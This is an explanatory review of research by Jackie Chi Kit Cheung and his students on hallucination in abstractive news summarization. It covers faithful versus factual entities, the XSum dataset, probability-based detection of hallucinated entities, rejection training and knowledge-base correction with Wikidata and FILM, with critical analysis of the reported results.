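# Faithfulness to the source and truth about the world in the work of Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and his students

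## What it means for a summary to be faithful or factual

Automatic summarization is the branch of natural language processing in which a program turns a long text into a short one that keeps the main content. Researchers have worked mostly on news articles. An extractive system picks sentences out of the document and joins them together. An abstractive system writes new sentences, and may use words that do not occur in the document. Abstractive summaries read more like the ones people write, but they can also include information that was never in the article.

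Researchers have usually treated every such addition as an error. Jackie Chi Kit Cheung, a computer scientist at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, has argued with his doctoral students that many additions are true and should be judged separately from the false ones. The argument depends on distinguishing whether the source document supports the summary from whether the summary is true.

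Most of this research concerns entities, meaning the named people, places, organizations, dates and numbers in a text. It also relies heavily on human-written reference summaries. Developers train a summarizer to imitate these references, then score its output by its resemblance to them, usually with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences two texts share. Neither step compares the output with the source document or with the world. If the references contain many facts from outside the source document, a model trained on them will learn to add such facts, whether or not they are true.

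### Two tests, four outcomes

A summary is faithful if the source document supports it. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains the fact. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) make this distinction in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, as does Dong (2022) in *Text Summarization beyond Seq2Seq Models for Salience, Faithfulness, and Factuality*, the slides of a doctoral defense at McGill. Both terms can apply to a whole summary or to a single entity in it.

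The main example in *Hallucinated but Factual!* is a BBC article about a plan to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the countries of the European Union. The article quotes a "Mr Juncker" without giving his first name or office. A summarizer built on BART, a pretrained language model, produced a sentence in which "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" sets out his proposals and remarks that Europe cannot house all the misery in the world. The remark is in the article and Juncker did make it, so that part of the sentence is both faithful and factual. His first name and title are factual but not faithful, because they are correct but don't appear in the article. They are still useful to a reader who has never heard of Juncker.

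A summary can also add something that is neither in the source nor true. In another of the paper's examples, a summary calls a café "Waverley", which is not the café's name and does not appear in the article.

A summary can be both faithful and false only if its source is wrong. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a bridge opened in 1974, when it actually opened in 1947, and a summarizer copies the date. The summary is faithful to the article but misinforms the reader. If the summarizer had written "1947" instead, the date would be correct, but the summary would be unfaithful to the article.

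### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The standard vocabulary comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google Research, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. An intrinsic hallucination misstates material from the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something the document does not contain.

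Their worked example is an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, but the system combined them wrongly, so the error is intrinsic. Another system produced "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the article mentions no Nigel. A third system placed the election in 2016, which is correct but not in the article. The same sentence also mentioned "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Since one sentence can contain both a true addition and a false one, there is good reason to judge each entity separately, as Cao, Dong and Cheung later did.

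Maynez and colleagues call any true hallucination factual, including some intrinsic ones. For example, a journalist might write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. Cao, Dong and Cheung use a more convenient definition, which counts only extrinsic additions that are true as "factual hallucinations". It excludes intrinsic cases, such as a summary that wrongly placed a power station in Swansea, which the story mentioned only as where a man came from.

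Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summarizer should make such additions. They argued that hallucinations are "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are factual given the document and background knowledge. By this standard, an addition has to be true and also improve the summary. They pointed out that people draw on what they already know when they summarize, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game.

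Their data did little to support this position. They took 500 articles from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence reference summaries, and collected five summaries of each article: the reference and one from each of four systems. Three trained annotators marked the hallucinations in every summary. Annotators then checked the 1,869 system summaries that contained hallucinations against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. The table gives percentages of summaries, and a hallucination counts only where all three annotators marked it.

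| Origin of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Transformer pretrained as BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Human reference | 7.4 | 73.1 | 23.1 | not checked |

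Even for the pretrained model, which did best, over 90% of the hallucinations were erroneous. Pretraining did help, since 7.8% of that model's summaries were unfaithful to the source but true, compared with 2.6% for the copying network. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to the background text the model was pretrained on. ROUGE's single-word version correlated only weakly with the annotators' judgments, at 0.197 for faithfulness and 0.125 for factuality.

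The 90% figure comes from a strict test, though. Annotators judged whole summaries, a summary passed only if they found support for everything in it, and all three had to agree. Under that rule, the sentence about Zac Goldwin is false even though its date is correct. The share of individual additions that were false must have been lower, but we can't tell from the counts by how much.

The procedure also does not allow for the misdated bridge. Faithful summaries went into the last column without any check against the world, and annotators were instructed to mark a summary non-factual if it contradicted its document, so "1947" would have counted as an error. Cao, Dong and Cheung likewise had annotators search the web only for entities that the article did not support. The two tests are independent by definition, but both groups trusted the article and applied the second test only to what had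 failed the first. This is a sensible way to save effort with BBC news, but it means that neither study measured how often a faithful summary is false.

### XSum and the missing first sentence

In the last and oddest row of the table, the human references contained hallucinations in 76.9% of cases, about as often as the machine summaries did. This is because of how Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*.

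Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. A BBC article opens with an introductory sentence written by a professional, typically the article's author, and labelled in the web page's code. They used the label to extract this sentence as the reference summary and kept the rest of the text as the source document. They also tested a simple baseline that copies an article's opening sentence, and for this they used the first sentence left after the extraction, which confirms that the introductory sentence was removed from the source. In the longer journal version, *What is this Article about?*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019) add that BBC readers see the introductory sentence first, often in bold, and read it together with the article.

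So the journalist was writing the beginning of the article, not summarizing a self-contained text. In the dataset's own showcase example, the reference reports that a man and a child have died after a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining article starts with "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach". "The incident" refers back to the removed sentence, and the remaining text mentions Lisbon but never Portugal. (Whether "Portugal" is then a hallucination depends on how much geography a reader may use to draw inferences from a document, which the definition leaves open.) Jean-Claude Juncker's full name was probably lost in a similar way, since news writers tend to give a full name and office at first mention and only a surname afterwards.

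Narayan and colleagues designed their dataset so that systems could not solve it by copying. The average reference is 23 words long, for an article of 431 words, and 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% in the CNN and Daily Mail datasets. Much of the difference is paraphrase, but some of it is names, places and dates that a model has to get from somewhere other than the article. Maynez and colleagues assumed that these additions by the journalists were true and left the references out of their factual check.

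### How Cheung came to the question

Cheung had encountered human additions well before neural summarizers made them a problem. At the University of Toronto, Cheung and Penn (2013), in *Towards Robust Abstractive Multi-Document Summarization*, asked whether human-written summaries could be rebuilt using only the source articles. They used data from a 2010 summarization workshop, which covered 46 news topics in five domains, such as terrorist attacks and criminal trials. Each summary, human or automatic, covered ten articles in up to 100 words. They broke the summaries into "caseframes", pairs of an event word and a grammatical role. For instance, "kill" with its direct object picks out the victim of an attack. They then computed the share of each summary's caseframes that also occurred in its source articles.

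The share was 0.99 for the automatic systems, nearly all of them extractive, and 0.77 for the human summaries. The human figure rose to 0.98 when Cheung and Penn added articles on other topics from the same domain, but only to 0.91 when they added the same number of articles from a different domain. They concluded that better ways of finding the central sentences of a text would not improve summarizers much, and that systems needed knowledge of the domain.

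The result is suggestive, but it bears only indirectly on the later question. A caseframe contains no names, so finding "kill" with an object in a report on another attack shows that such statements are common in the domain but supplies no fact about the attack being summarized. A plain paraphrase of the source also counts as missing from it, and two thirds of the improvement came from adding text of any kind. No one checked whether the summaries were true. The study does show that people who write summaries go beyond the source, at least in their wording.

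In 2020 Cheung co-wrote two papers on repairing summaries automatically. Both take the source document as the only standard and use "factual" for what is here called faithful. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained BART to restore reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail that they had deliberately corrupted. They swapped a name, number or date for another of the same kind from the article, or changed a pronoun. In their opening example, the corrector changes "France's memorial day" back to Israel's, as in the article. It restored 62% of the artificially corrupted summaries exactly, but repaired 11 of 62 real summaries that annotators had found inconsistent. Cao and colleagues attributed the gap to the variety of real errors. The wrong names, numbers and dates in the training material all came from the article, so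 the corrector was trained on intrinsic errors and hardly at all on additions from outside.

*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach. Dong did most of the work as an intern at Microsoft. The system, SpanFact, blanks out the entities in a summary and fills each blank with a span copied from the source. If it finds no suitable span, it puts the original entity back. A true entity that isn't in the source can therefore remain in the summary, but SpanFact can never add one. On XSum summaries from one model, the correction raised a question-answering measure of agreement with the source from 12.78 to 24.14, while single-word ROUGE against the journalists' sentences fell from 37.78 to 36.24. This small drop would be expected if some of the overwritten entities matched those in the journalists' sentences. Dong and colleagues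 noted that, because of how XSum was built, many entities in its reference summaries don't appear in the source, and they saw this as a likely cause of the models' errors.

A year later Cao, Dong and Cheung looked at the same dataset and drew a different lesson. In a paper at the 2022 Association for Computational Linguistics conference, they argued that hallucinations are "not always undesirable", because many are true and some help the reader. They worded this carefully, writing that true additions "may be less deleterious or even potentially beneficial" compared with false ones. To show that additions can help readers, they relied on examples like Juncker's title. Their experiments centred on a detector that uses a model's probabilities to separate true additions from false ones, and measured truth and agreement with the source rather than how much readers understood.

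*Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) traces additions in reference summaries to Wikidata, a public store of facts, and uses such facts to correct generated summaries. Cheung supervised Dong's doctorate but is not an author of this paper. Dong did the work as an intern at Google Research, where Wieting and Verga were based, and presented it on 28 November 2022 as the factuality part of the thesis defense. The paper claims that faithfulness and factuality scores can move in opposite directions when reference summaries contain many entities from outside the article, as in XSum. A system raises its faithfulness score by keeping to entities in the article, but raises its factuality score by matching the ones the journalist added.

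## Separating true additions from false ones by a model's probabilities

In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao and colleagues tried to tell true additions from false ones without looking anything up. They had noticed that many of the entities a summarizer adds have a low probability under the summarizer itself, and they suspected that the least probable ones were mostly false. To test this, they needed a collection of entities that people had labeled true or false, and they made one because none existed.

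### The annotated entities

They used BART, one of the strongest summarizers at the time, to summarize 800 random articles from XSum's test set, and extracted 2,838 entities from the summaries. Two of the authors and three graduate students labelled the entities and searched the web for any that the article did not support.

The article supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were false additions, and 1.9% were intrinsic errors. Cao and colleagues left the intrinsic errors out of their experiments. Annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.809, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

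So about half of BART's additions were true, far more than the strict whole-summary test of Maynez and colleagues had suggested for older models.

If the annotators found nothing online to prove or disprove an addition, they labelled it false. This rule is cautious for news, but it means the false group probably includes some true facts that are too obscure to look up, such as a private person's age. Cao and colleagues don't say how many labels depend on this rule. It may also make their method look more accurate than it is, because a fact that is hard to find online is likely to be rare in a language model's training data and so to get a low probability from the model.

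### Prior and posterior probability

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cao and colleagues computed two probabilities for each entity. The prior is its probability given only the rest of the summary, and the posterior is its probability given the rest of the summary and the source document. Let the entity e consist of the tokens e₁ to eₙ, let c be the summary with the entity removed, and let S be the source. Then:

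prior(e) = P(e₁ | c) × P(e₂ | e₁, c) × … × P(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁, c)

posterior(e) = Q(e₁ | c, S) × Q(e₂ | e₁, c, S) × … × Q(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁, c, S)

P is the pretrained BART model, which can fill a gap in a text. Q is a copy of BART that Cao and colleagues trained further on XSum. They blanked out one random entity in each reference summary, and the model learned to restore it from the article and the rest of the summary.

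The gap-filling model is given the whole sentence around the gap, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about which name belongs there. An ordinary summarizer, which they could have used instead, writes from left to right. After the words "A chameleon that was found in a", a sentence can continue in many ways, and a low probability may only mean that another continuation was just as good. Most factual entities got a higher probability from the gap-filling model than from a left-to-right one.

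Cao and colleagues expected the posterior of a false entity to stay about as low as its prior, because the article would supply no evidence for it. For a supported entity, the model can find the answer in the article. A true addition is harder to predict because the model has to combine clues in the article with something it learned in training. The average posteriors fit this: 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

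They used a nearest-neighbor classifier, EntFA, to classify entities from these probabilities. It represents each entity by its prior, its posterior and whether it appears in the article (1 if so, 0 if not). For a new entity, it finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and takes two majority votes, one on whether the entity is a hallucination and one on whether it is factual.

One of the annotated summaries says that a chameleon was found in a "Cardiff park". The BBC article names Marl Park and quotes RSPCA Cymru, an animal charity, but never mentions Cardiff. The annotators confirmed the location online. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the model splits the name into "Car" and "diff". Without the article, it gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8, so the prior is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. With the article, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.96, so the posterior is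 0.72. The third value, which records whether the name appears in the article, is 0. Among the 20 nearest labelled entities, suppose 15 are true additions, 4 are false additions and 1 is supported. Then 19 of the 20 are hallucinations and 16 are factual, so the classifier labels "Cardiff" a true addition. A made-up café name with a prior of 0.01 and a posterior of 0.03 would have mostly false additions as its nearest neighbours, so the classifier would label it a false addition.

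### How accurate the detector was

Cao and colleagues held back 30% of the summaries for testing. EntFA was 90.95% accurate at judging whether an entity was factual. Word overlap, which treats anything missing from the article as false, scored 81.25%. An older probability method, adapted from work by Katja Filippova on turning data into text, scored 84.54%. This method labels an entity false if the entity is missing from the article and its prior exceeds its posterior.

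According to a later paper by the group, 701 of the 835 entities in the test set were factual, so a program that called every entity factual would have scored 84.0%. Word overlap scored lower than that, and the older method scored barely higher. EntFA made about 44% fewer errors than such a program would, which is a real improvement, though a smaller one than a reader might assume from its 91% accuracy.

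Most entities are also easy to classify because they appear in the article. When Cao and colleagues had the classifier sort entities into three classes, it did very well on supported entities and much worse on additions. For each class, precision is the share of entities assigned to the class that belong in it, and recall is the share of entities belonging in the class that are assigned to it.

| Class | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
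|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 97.9 | 92.4 |
| True addition | 60.8 | 84.9 |
| False addition | 71.4 | 56.2 |

The classifier was wrong about nearly four in ten of the entities it labelled true additions, and it missed 44% of the false additions. A newsroom using it would still have needed a person to check additions before approving them.

The posterior mattered most for judging whether an entity was factual. Removing it lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 81.8 to 70.3, compared with 77.2 without word overlap and 80.1 without the prior. Word overlap mattered most for detecting hallucinations, where removing it lowered F1 from 91.9 to 74.8 and removing either probability lowered it by less than a point. The prior added the least to the factuality judgment, although the original idea was that the change from prior to posterior would reveal false entities.

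Cao and colleagues also compared the detector with people's ratings of whole summaries, scoring each summary by its least trustworthy entity. The correlation was 0.183 on FRANK, a benchmark for factuality measures, and 0.268 on a set of ratings that Wang, Cho and Lewis collected in 2020. The best competing measures reached 0.156 and 0.175. All four correlations are weak, and even the highest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings. One likely reason is that a summary can get every name right and still be wrong about what happened.

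### Training a summarizer with the detector

Cao and colleagues then used EntFA to keep a summarizer from imitating false additions in its training references. They trained the summarizer by offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples with a numerical reward for each step. They first ran EntFA on all the entities in XSum's training references. Each token of an entity that EntFA labelled false received a reward of −r, with r set to 2 or 4. For every other token, the reward was the probability that an ordinarily trained summarizer gave it.

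The training weights each token by its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens in the summary. A false amount of money at the end of a sentence therefore also lowers the weight of the words before it, such as "has been awarded", so the model learns to avoid sentences that need a fact it doesn't have.

The table compares the resulting summarizers. Loss truncation is an earlier method that drops the training examples a model fits worst. FEQA and DAE are outside measures of agreement with the article. FEQA generates questions from the summary and compares the answers, while DAE checks whether the article supports the grammatical relations in the summary.

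| Training | ROUGE-1 | Entities EntFA rates factual (%) | Entities not in the article (%) | FEQA | DAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 82.8 | 42.0 | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| Loss truncation, stronger setting | 42.7 | 84.1 | 40.6 | 26.7 | 38.8 |
| Reward from the older probability method | 43.2 | 87.4 | 38.2 | 24.2 | 31.3 |
| EntFA reward, r = 2 | 44.6 | 90.1 | 37.2 | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| EntFA reward, r = 4 | 43.0 | 92.5 | 32.8 | 27.3 | 40.8 |

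The rise from 82.8% to 92.5% is the largest gain in the table and the least trustworthy, because EntFA provided both the training reward and the rating. A summarizer trained to score well on a classifier will do so whether or not it has become more truthful. The third row shows that the rating can mislead, because EntFA rated more of that model's entities factual than the ordinary model's, while the FEQA and DAE scores both fell.

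The summarizers trained with EntFA's own reward did improve on the outside measures, by 1.4 points on FEQA and 6.2 on DAE at the stronger setting. This is decent evidence that they became more faithful, but not that their additions were more often true, since both measures compare a summary only with the article. The trained models also added fewer entities from outside the article, and leaving out Juncker's correct title would raise a summary's faithfulness just as leaving out a false one would.

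An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to an independent test of truth. Cao and colleagues trained BART on 50,000 examples whose reference summaries contained entities missing from the article, then examined the entities it added when summarizing the test articles. Of the 7,358 additions that EntFA rated factual, 50.5% also appeared in the journalist's reference summary, compared with 12.7% of those it rated false. If the journalists were right, EntFA can partly distinguish true additions from false ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining additions rated factual were true.

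The same experiments help explain the fall in ROUGE. As Cao and colleagues replaced clean training examples with ones like these, keeping the total number fixed, ROUGE rose and the share of entities rated factual fell. A model that adds facts from outside the source sometimes matches the journalist's words by chance, which raises ROUGE. A summary that scores a point or two lower may therefore be no worse for the reader.

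### Learned association and truth

EntFA has no database of facts, so any link between Marl Park and Cardiff has to come from the model's training text. Cao and colleagues investigated whether that text was BART's general pretraining data or XSum. They trained a second gap-filling model on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and compared the two models' posteriors. The posteriors were similar for supported entities, but many true additions had a high posterior under the XSum model and a very low one under the CNN/Daily Mail model.

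For each true addition, they then took the logarithm of the ratio between the two posteriors and retrieved the ten most similar training articles from each dataset. When the logarithm was at least 5 (a ratio of about 150 or more, if they used natural logarithms), the entity appeared on average 2.19 times in the similar XSum examples and 0.77 times in the CNN and Daily Mail ones. When it was zero or less, the averages were 2.85 for XSum and 2.46 for CNN and Daily Mail. Cao and colleagues concluded that the knowledge behind many true additions came from the XSum training set.

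A high posterior, then, often means that similar BBC stories mentioned the same name. Within one news archive, that is a good sign that the name is correct, because the BBC is usually right and often covers the same people and places. But a name can keep a high posterior after the facts have changed. Suppose a summarizer trained on XSum, whose articles end in 2017, receives a 2020 article that quotes the European Commission president without a name. It would probably still give "Jean-Claude Juncker" a high posterior, although he left office in 2019. Testing on XSum can't reveal this failure, because its test articles come from the same outlet and years as its training articles.

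Common names pose a related danger. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations In Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) found that summarizers are more likely to assign more probability to hallucinated content when they are uncertain. The researchers suggest that an uncertain model falls back on text that was frequent in training. The prior should help a detector here, since it measures how probable a name is regardless of the article, but it contributed little in EntFA.

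The detector can still be useful, but its classifications come without a reason that anyone can check, whereas Dong and colleagues could point to an entry in Wikidata.

### Learning to reject

Later in 2022 the same three researchers and Jingyi He published a method that needs no truth labels, in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2022). They treat unsupported facts in the references as noise and train the summarizer to recognize where such facts are likely to occur. Their example is an article about a new cancer research centre in Manchester. The journalist's sentence mentions £12.8m of government funding, a figure that isn't in the article. BART's six best candidate summaries gave six different amounts, from £1.2m to £5m.

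The method adds one more option to the model's vocabulary, a rejection token. During training, the loss for each entity token in a reference is:

loss = −(1 − p_r) × log(p_y / (1 − p_r)) − α × log(1 − p_r)

Here p_y is the probability of the reference token, p_r is the probability of rejection, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes rejection. The fraction p_y / (1 − p_r) is the reference token's probability among the real words only. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this fraction is 0.001 for "12.8" and that α is 1. The loss is 6.9 with no rejection and 3.0 with p_r at 0.9, so rejecting is better. For an easy name with a probability of 0.9, the same p_r would raise the loss from 0.1 to 2.3.

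The finished summarizer uses the rejection probabilities to lower the scores of candidate summaries, with a weight λ that the developer chooses. It never outputs the rejection token itself. In the Manchester case, the summarizer left out the funding and wrote that details of the new centre had been revealed.

Cao and colleagues tested the model on the annotated entities from the earlier paper, giving it each summary up to the entity. It rejected 77.6% of the false additions, 25.4% of the true ones and 13.0% of the supported entities. Since the training used only the loss, the large gap between false and true additions must reflect how predictable they were from the training data, which fits the view that these methods measure association. The model also lost a third of the true additions, which *Hallucinated but Factual!* had defended, counting cases where it replaced an entity with a vaguer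 description. Doubling α cut rejections of factual entities from about 15% to 6.8%, but it also cut rejections of false additions to 68.7%.

The comparison with the earlier reward method supports the worry about circular scoring. With r = 4 and λ = 2, the two methods had nearly equal ROUGE-1 scores, 43.0 for reward and 43.4 for rejection. EntFA rated 7.5% of the reward model's entities false, against 11.5% of the rejection model's, but Cao and colleagues suspected that the reward method did better here because they had trained it on EntFA's judgments. The rejection model scored higher on DAE (42.6 against 40.8) and on FactCC, another measure of agreement with the article (29.3 against 24.0). Even without any marking down of candidates, rejection training raised DAE from 34.6 to 39.1 while ROUGE-1 stayed at 45.1.

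They also had people compare summaries of 150 articles. The annotators preferred the rejection model in 39.3% of cases and ordinary BART in 23.3%, and rated the rest equal. Agreement between annotators was only fair, with a kappa of 0.309. The annotators had to judge summaries against the article and avoid outside knowledge beyond common sense, so a summary that correctly placed the chameleon in Cardiff could have lost to one that left the city out.

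## Supplying missing facts from a knowledge base

A knowledge base stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Wimblington, historic county, Cambridgeshire). In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong and colleagues used facts from Wikidata to explain the additions in reference summaries and to correct machine-written summaries. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to remove additions, for instance by training only on references whose entities all occur in the source, but Dong and colleagues wanted to keep them and make them accurate.

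The main example is a BBC report on a fire at "Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington". The article doesn't explain what Plasgran is or which county Wimblington is in. A summarizer generated a sentence about a large fire at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire, while the journalist's summary mentioned a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire. Wikidata links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire and Plasgran to plastic recycling, and the correction system changed the location in the generated summary to "a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire".

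The system changes only entities, so the corrected sentence still says that a fire "has broken out", although the article reports that firefighters had it under control the night before.

### How many additions Wikidata can account for

Dong and colleagues ran Google's entity-linking service on each article and its reference summary. The service finds names and matches each to its Wikidata entry, so that "the US" and "America" count as the same place. They then collected every Wikidata fact whose subject appeared in the article and checked whether the entities in the reference summary were among the objects of those facts.

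In XSum, 40.1% of the locations in the reference summaries also appeared in the article. Adding one-step facts from Wikidata raised this to 59.8%, which supplied about a third of the missing locations. Some locations take two steps to reach. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, and Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii. But a second step raised coverage only to 60.2% and a third to 60.3%, while the average number of facts per article grew from 790 at one step to 5,365 at two. The first step raised coverage less for other types of entity, by 8 percentage points for people and 13 for organizations.

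Dong and colleagues conclude that the added entities are "not aberrations" but examples of world knowledge connecting the article to its summary. Coverage alone can't establish that, because a set of 790 facts about British places contains many place names, and some, such as England, would appear for almost any domestic BBC story. Dong and colleagues don't report how often a reference's locations appear among the facts for an unrelated article, which would have shown how much of the coverage is coincidence.

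### Appending facts to the article

The simplest way to give a summarizer these facts is to write them out after the article. Dong and colleagues turned each triple into words, such as "Simon Coveney country of citizen Ireland", and trained T5-3B, a pretrained model with three billion parameters, on the articles with these words appended. They used only facts about locations. For comparison, they appended random words and random facts.

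| Input | ROUGE-1 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 43.67 | 23.71 |
| Article and random words | 44.40 | 23.72 |
| Article and random facts | 44.59 | 24.11 |
| Article and linked location facts | 44.83 | 24.15 |

Random words produced more than half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and linked facts beat random facts by only 0.24 points. On FactCC, which scores agreement with the article, the difference was 0.04. Dong and colleagues call the effect of random words "intriguing" but don't explain it. In their later experiments, an unaided T5-3B scored 45.14 on XSum, higher than every row of this table. Differences of this size may therefore have little to do with the facts.

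The test also put the linked facts at a disadvantage, because most of them didn't fit in the 1,024-token input. At an average of 7.8 tokens per fact, the input had room for about 130 facts even without the article, and the program cut off the rest. In many cases the useful fact was probably among those it cut. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that linked facts help in this form, or that they couldn't help if someone first picked out the relevant ones.

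### Masking the entities and filling them in again

The second method avoids the length limit by keeping the facts outside the input. It has four steps:

1. T5-3B writes a summary of the article.
2. The entity linker finds the entities in the summary and replaces them with blanks.
3. A second model reads the article and the blanked summary, and searches a separate memory of facts for each blank.
4. The second model predicts an entity for each blank.

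In a January 2022 *Research Statement*, Dong groups this method with the two 2020 correction papers as "generating then correcting" and acknowledges that such pipelines are prone to cascading errors. SpanFact, one of the 2020 systems, also blanked out entities but could fill the blanks only with words from the source, whereas the new method can bring in a name from outside it.

The second model is FILM, the Fact Injected Language Model, which Verga, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge*, designed to answer questions. Each entry in its memory has a key, made from a subject and a relation, and a value, which is the set of matching objects. The key (Charles Darwin, born in), for example, leads to the United Kingdom. FILM represents the blank and every key as vectors, lists of numbers, and retrieves the key whose vector best matches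 the blank's. It then combines the retrieved fact with its own guess:

q = λ × c + (1 − λ) × f

Here c is the vector FILM computes from the text alone, f is the vector for the retrieved objects, and λ is the probability FILM gives to a "null" fact, which means that nothing in the memory fits. FILM fills the blank with the entity whose vector best matches q. In the Wimblington case, if λ were 0.2, the retrieved county would have a weight of 0.8 and the guess from the text 0.2.

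FILM is trained on passages with one entity blanked out. A fact counts as right if its subject appears in the passage and its object is the missing entity. If there is no such fact, the right answer is "null". No one has to label the right fact for each training example, but this method also rewards coincidental links between a passage and a fact.

An editor can inspect the retrieved fact, but when λ is high the entity comes mostly from what the model learned in training. The memory is also smaller than Wikidata. Verga and colleagues filled it with 1.54 million facts, keeping only those whose subject and object appear together at least ten times on Wikipedia pages. If Dong and colleagues kept this rule, the memory would have lacked many facts about villages and small companies, which local news stories tend to need.

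Five years earlier, Cheung had co-written a McGill paper on a similar task, *World Knowledge for Reading Comprehension* (Long, Bengio and colleagues, 2017). The researchers blanked out entities in web pages and trained models to restore them using descriptions from Freebase, another knowledge base. Most of the entities were rare, with 92.8% appearing ten times or fewer in a collection of 269,469 documents. A model without descriptions chose the correct entity 39.6% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a model that read the first sentence of each candidate's description. A third model, which also used the other blanks in the document, reached 56.6%.

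One test sentence placed a woman somewhere in Cyprus, with the name of the place left blank. The model without descriptions chose Istanbul, which appears 86 times in the data. The best model chose Larnaca, which never appears in the training set but has a description that mentions Cyprus. The task was easier than correcting a summary because the models chose among entities removed from the same document, 3.35 on average, and never had to supply a name from outside it. Long and colleagues used descriptions of entities and suggested using relations between them in future work. Their paper is a forerunner in method, but Dong and colleagues don't cite it, so it isn't a known influence.

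### What the revision improved and what it damaged

Dong and colleagues scored each entity by whether its Wikidata entry matched that of an entity in the journalist's sentence. The table gives their results for XSum summaries before and after FILM revised them.

| Entity | In the article? | Match before (%) | Match after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No | 68.72 | 73.40 |
| Location | Yes | 64.29 | 65.32 |
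| Person | No | 79.95 | 76.07 |
| Person | Yes | 79.80 | 72.63 |
| Organization | No | 66.80 | 50.08 |
| Organization | Yes | 73.96 | 55.50 |

Revision improved accuracy on locations but reduced it on persons and organizations. The gain was mostly confined to XSum. On a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles, accuracy on locations missing from the article rose only from 29.58% to 30.31%.

Dong and colleagues also tried a second T5 as the revision model, to see whether blanking and refilling would help without a knowledge base. On XSum, accuracy on absent locations was almost unchanged at 68.73%, so the gain with FILM came from something particular to that model. That could be its stored facts or its separate memory of entities, which is learned from Wikipedia text. Verga and colleagues had found that FILM answered more questions correctly than Entities as Experts, an earlier model with the entity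 memory but not the facts (54.7% against 47.4% on one standard set). Dong and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for summaries.

They attribute the differences between types of entity to Wikidata's coverage and to the difficulty of finding the relevant fact. Their figures fit the coverage explanation poorly. When they gave FILM the journalists' sentences with the entities blanked out, it restored 65% of the people missing from the article but only 14% of the works of art, although Wikidata added 8 points of coverage for people and 15 for works of art. A simpler cause may be that the method replaces entities without first checking whether they are wrong. About 80% of the people already matched the reference, so most replacements could only do harm. Revising only the entities that a detector flagged might avoid some of this damage, but they didn't test that.

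Dong and colleagues also point out that a correct replacement can lower the score. If the article and the reference both mention Manhattan and FILM writes "New York City", the summary is still true but no longer matches. Some of the losses must come from such replacements, but they are unlikely to explain all of the nearly 17-point fall for organizations. A less specific name also gives the reader less information.

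Revision with FILM also made the summaries slightly less faithful to the article, at least by the two measures used. On XSum, FactCC fell from 22.84 to 21.32. Dong and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge makes a summary less like its source, which lowers its score on faithfulness measures. But FactCC fell by exactly the same amount with the T5 reviser, which had no knowledge base. Results on the other measure, which checks the summary's entities against the article, fit the explanation better, since the score fell from 73.85 to 73.15 with FILM and rose to 74.21 with T5.

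In the abstract of the April 2022 version, Dong and colleagues wrote that a knowledge base could improve both the faithfulness and the factuality of summaries. In the abstract of the version published that December, they claimed only better factuality. Their results can support only this narrower claim, and only for locations. They still go too far in the conclusion, where they write that the pipeline "can guarantee better factuality" given a solid knowledge base.

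### The human comparison

Matching the journalist's choice doesn't establish that an entity is factual, so Dong and colleagues also had three annotators judge factuality. The annotators saw the article, the reference, the summary with the entity blanked out, and the original and revised entities in random order. They chose the more factual entity or rated the two equal, and could use a search engine when neither the article nor the reference settled the question. Across 288 judgments, they preferred the revised entity in 26.7% and the original in 22.3%. They rated both factual in 17.7% and both non-factual in 31.3%.

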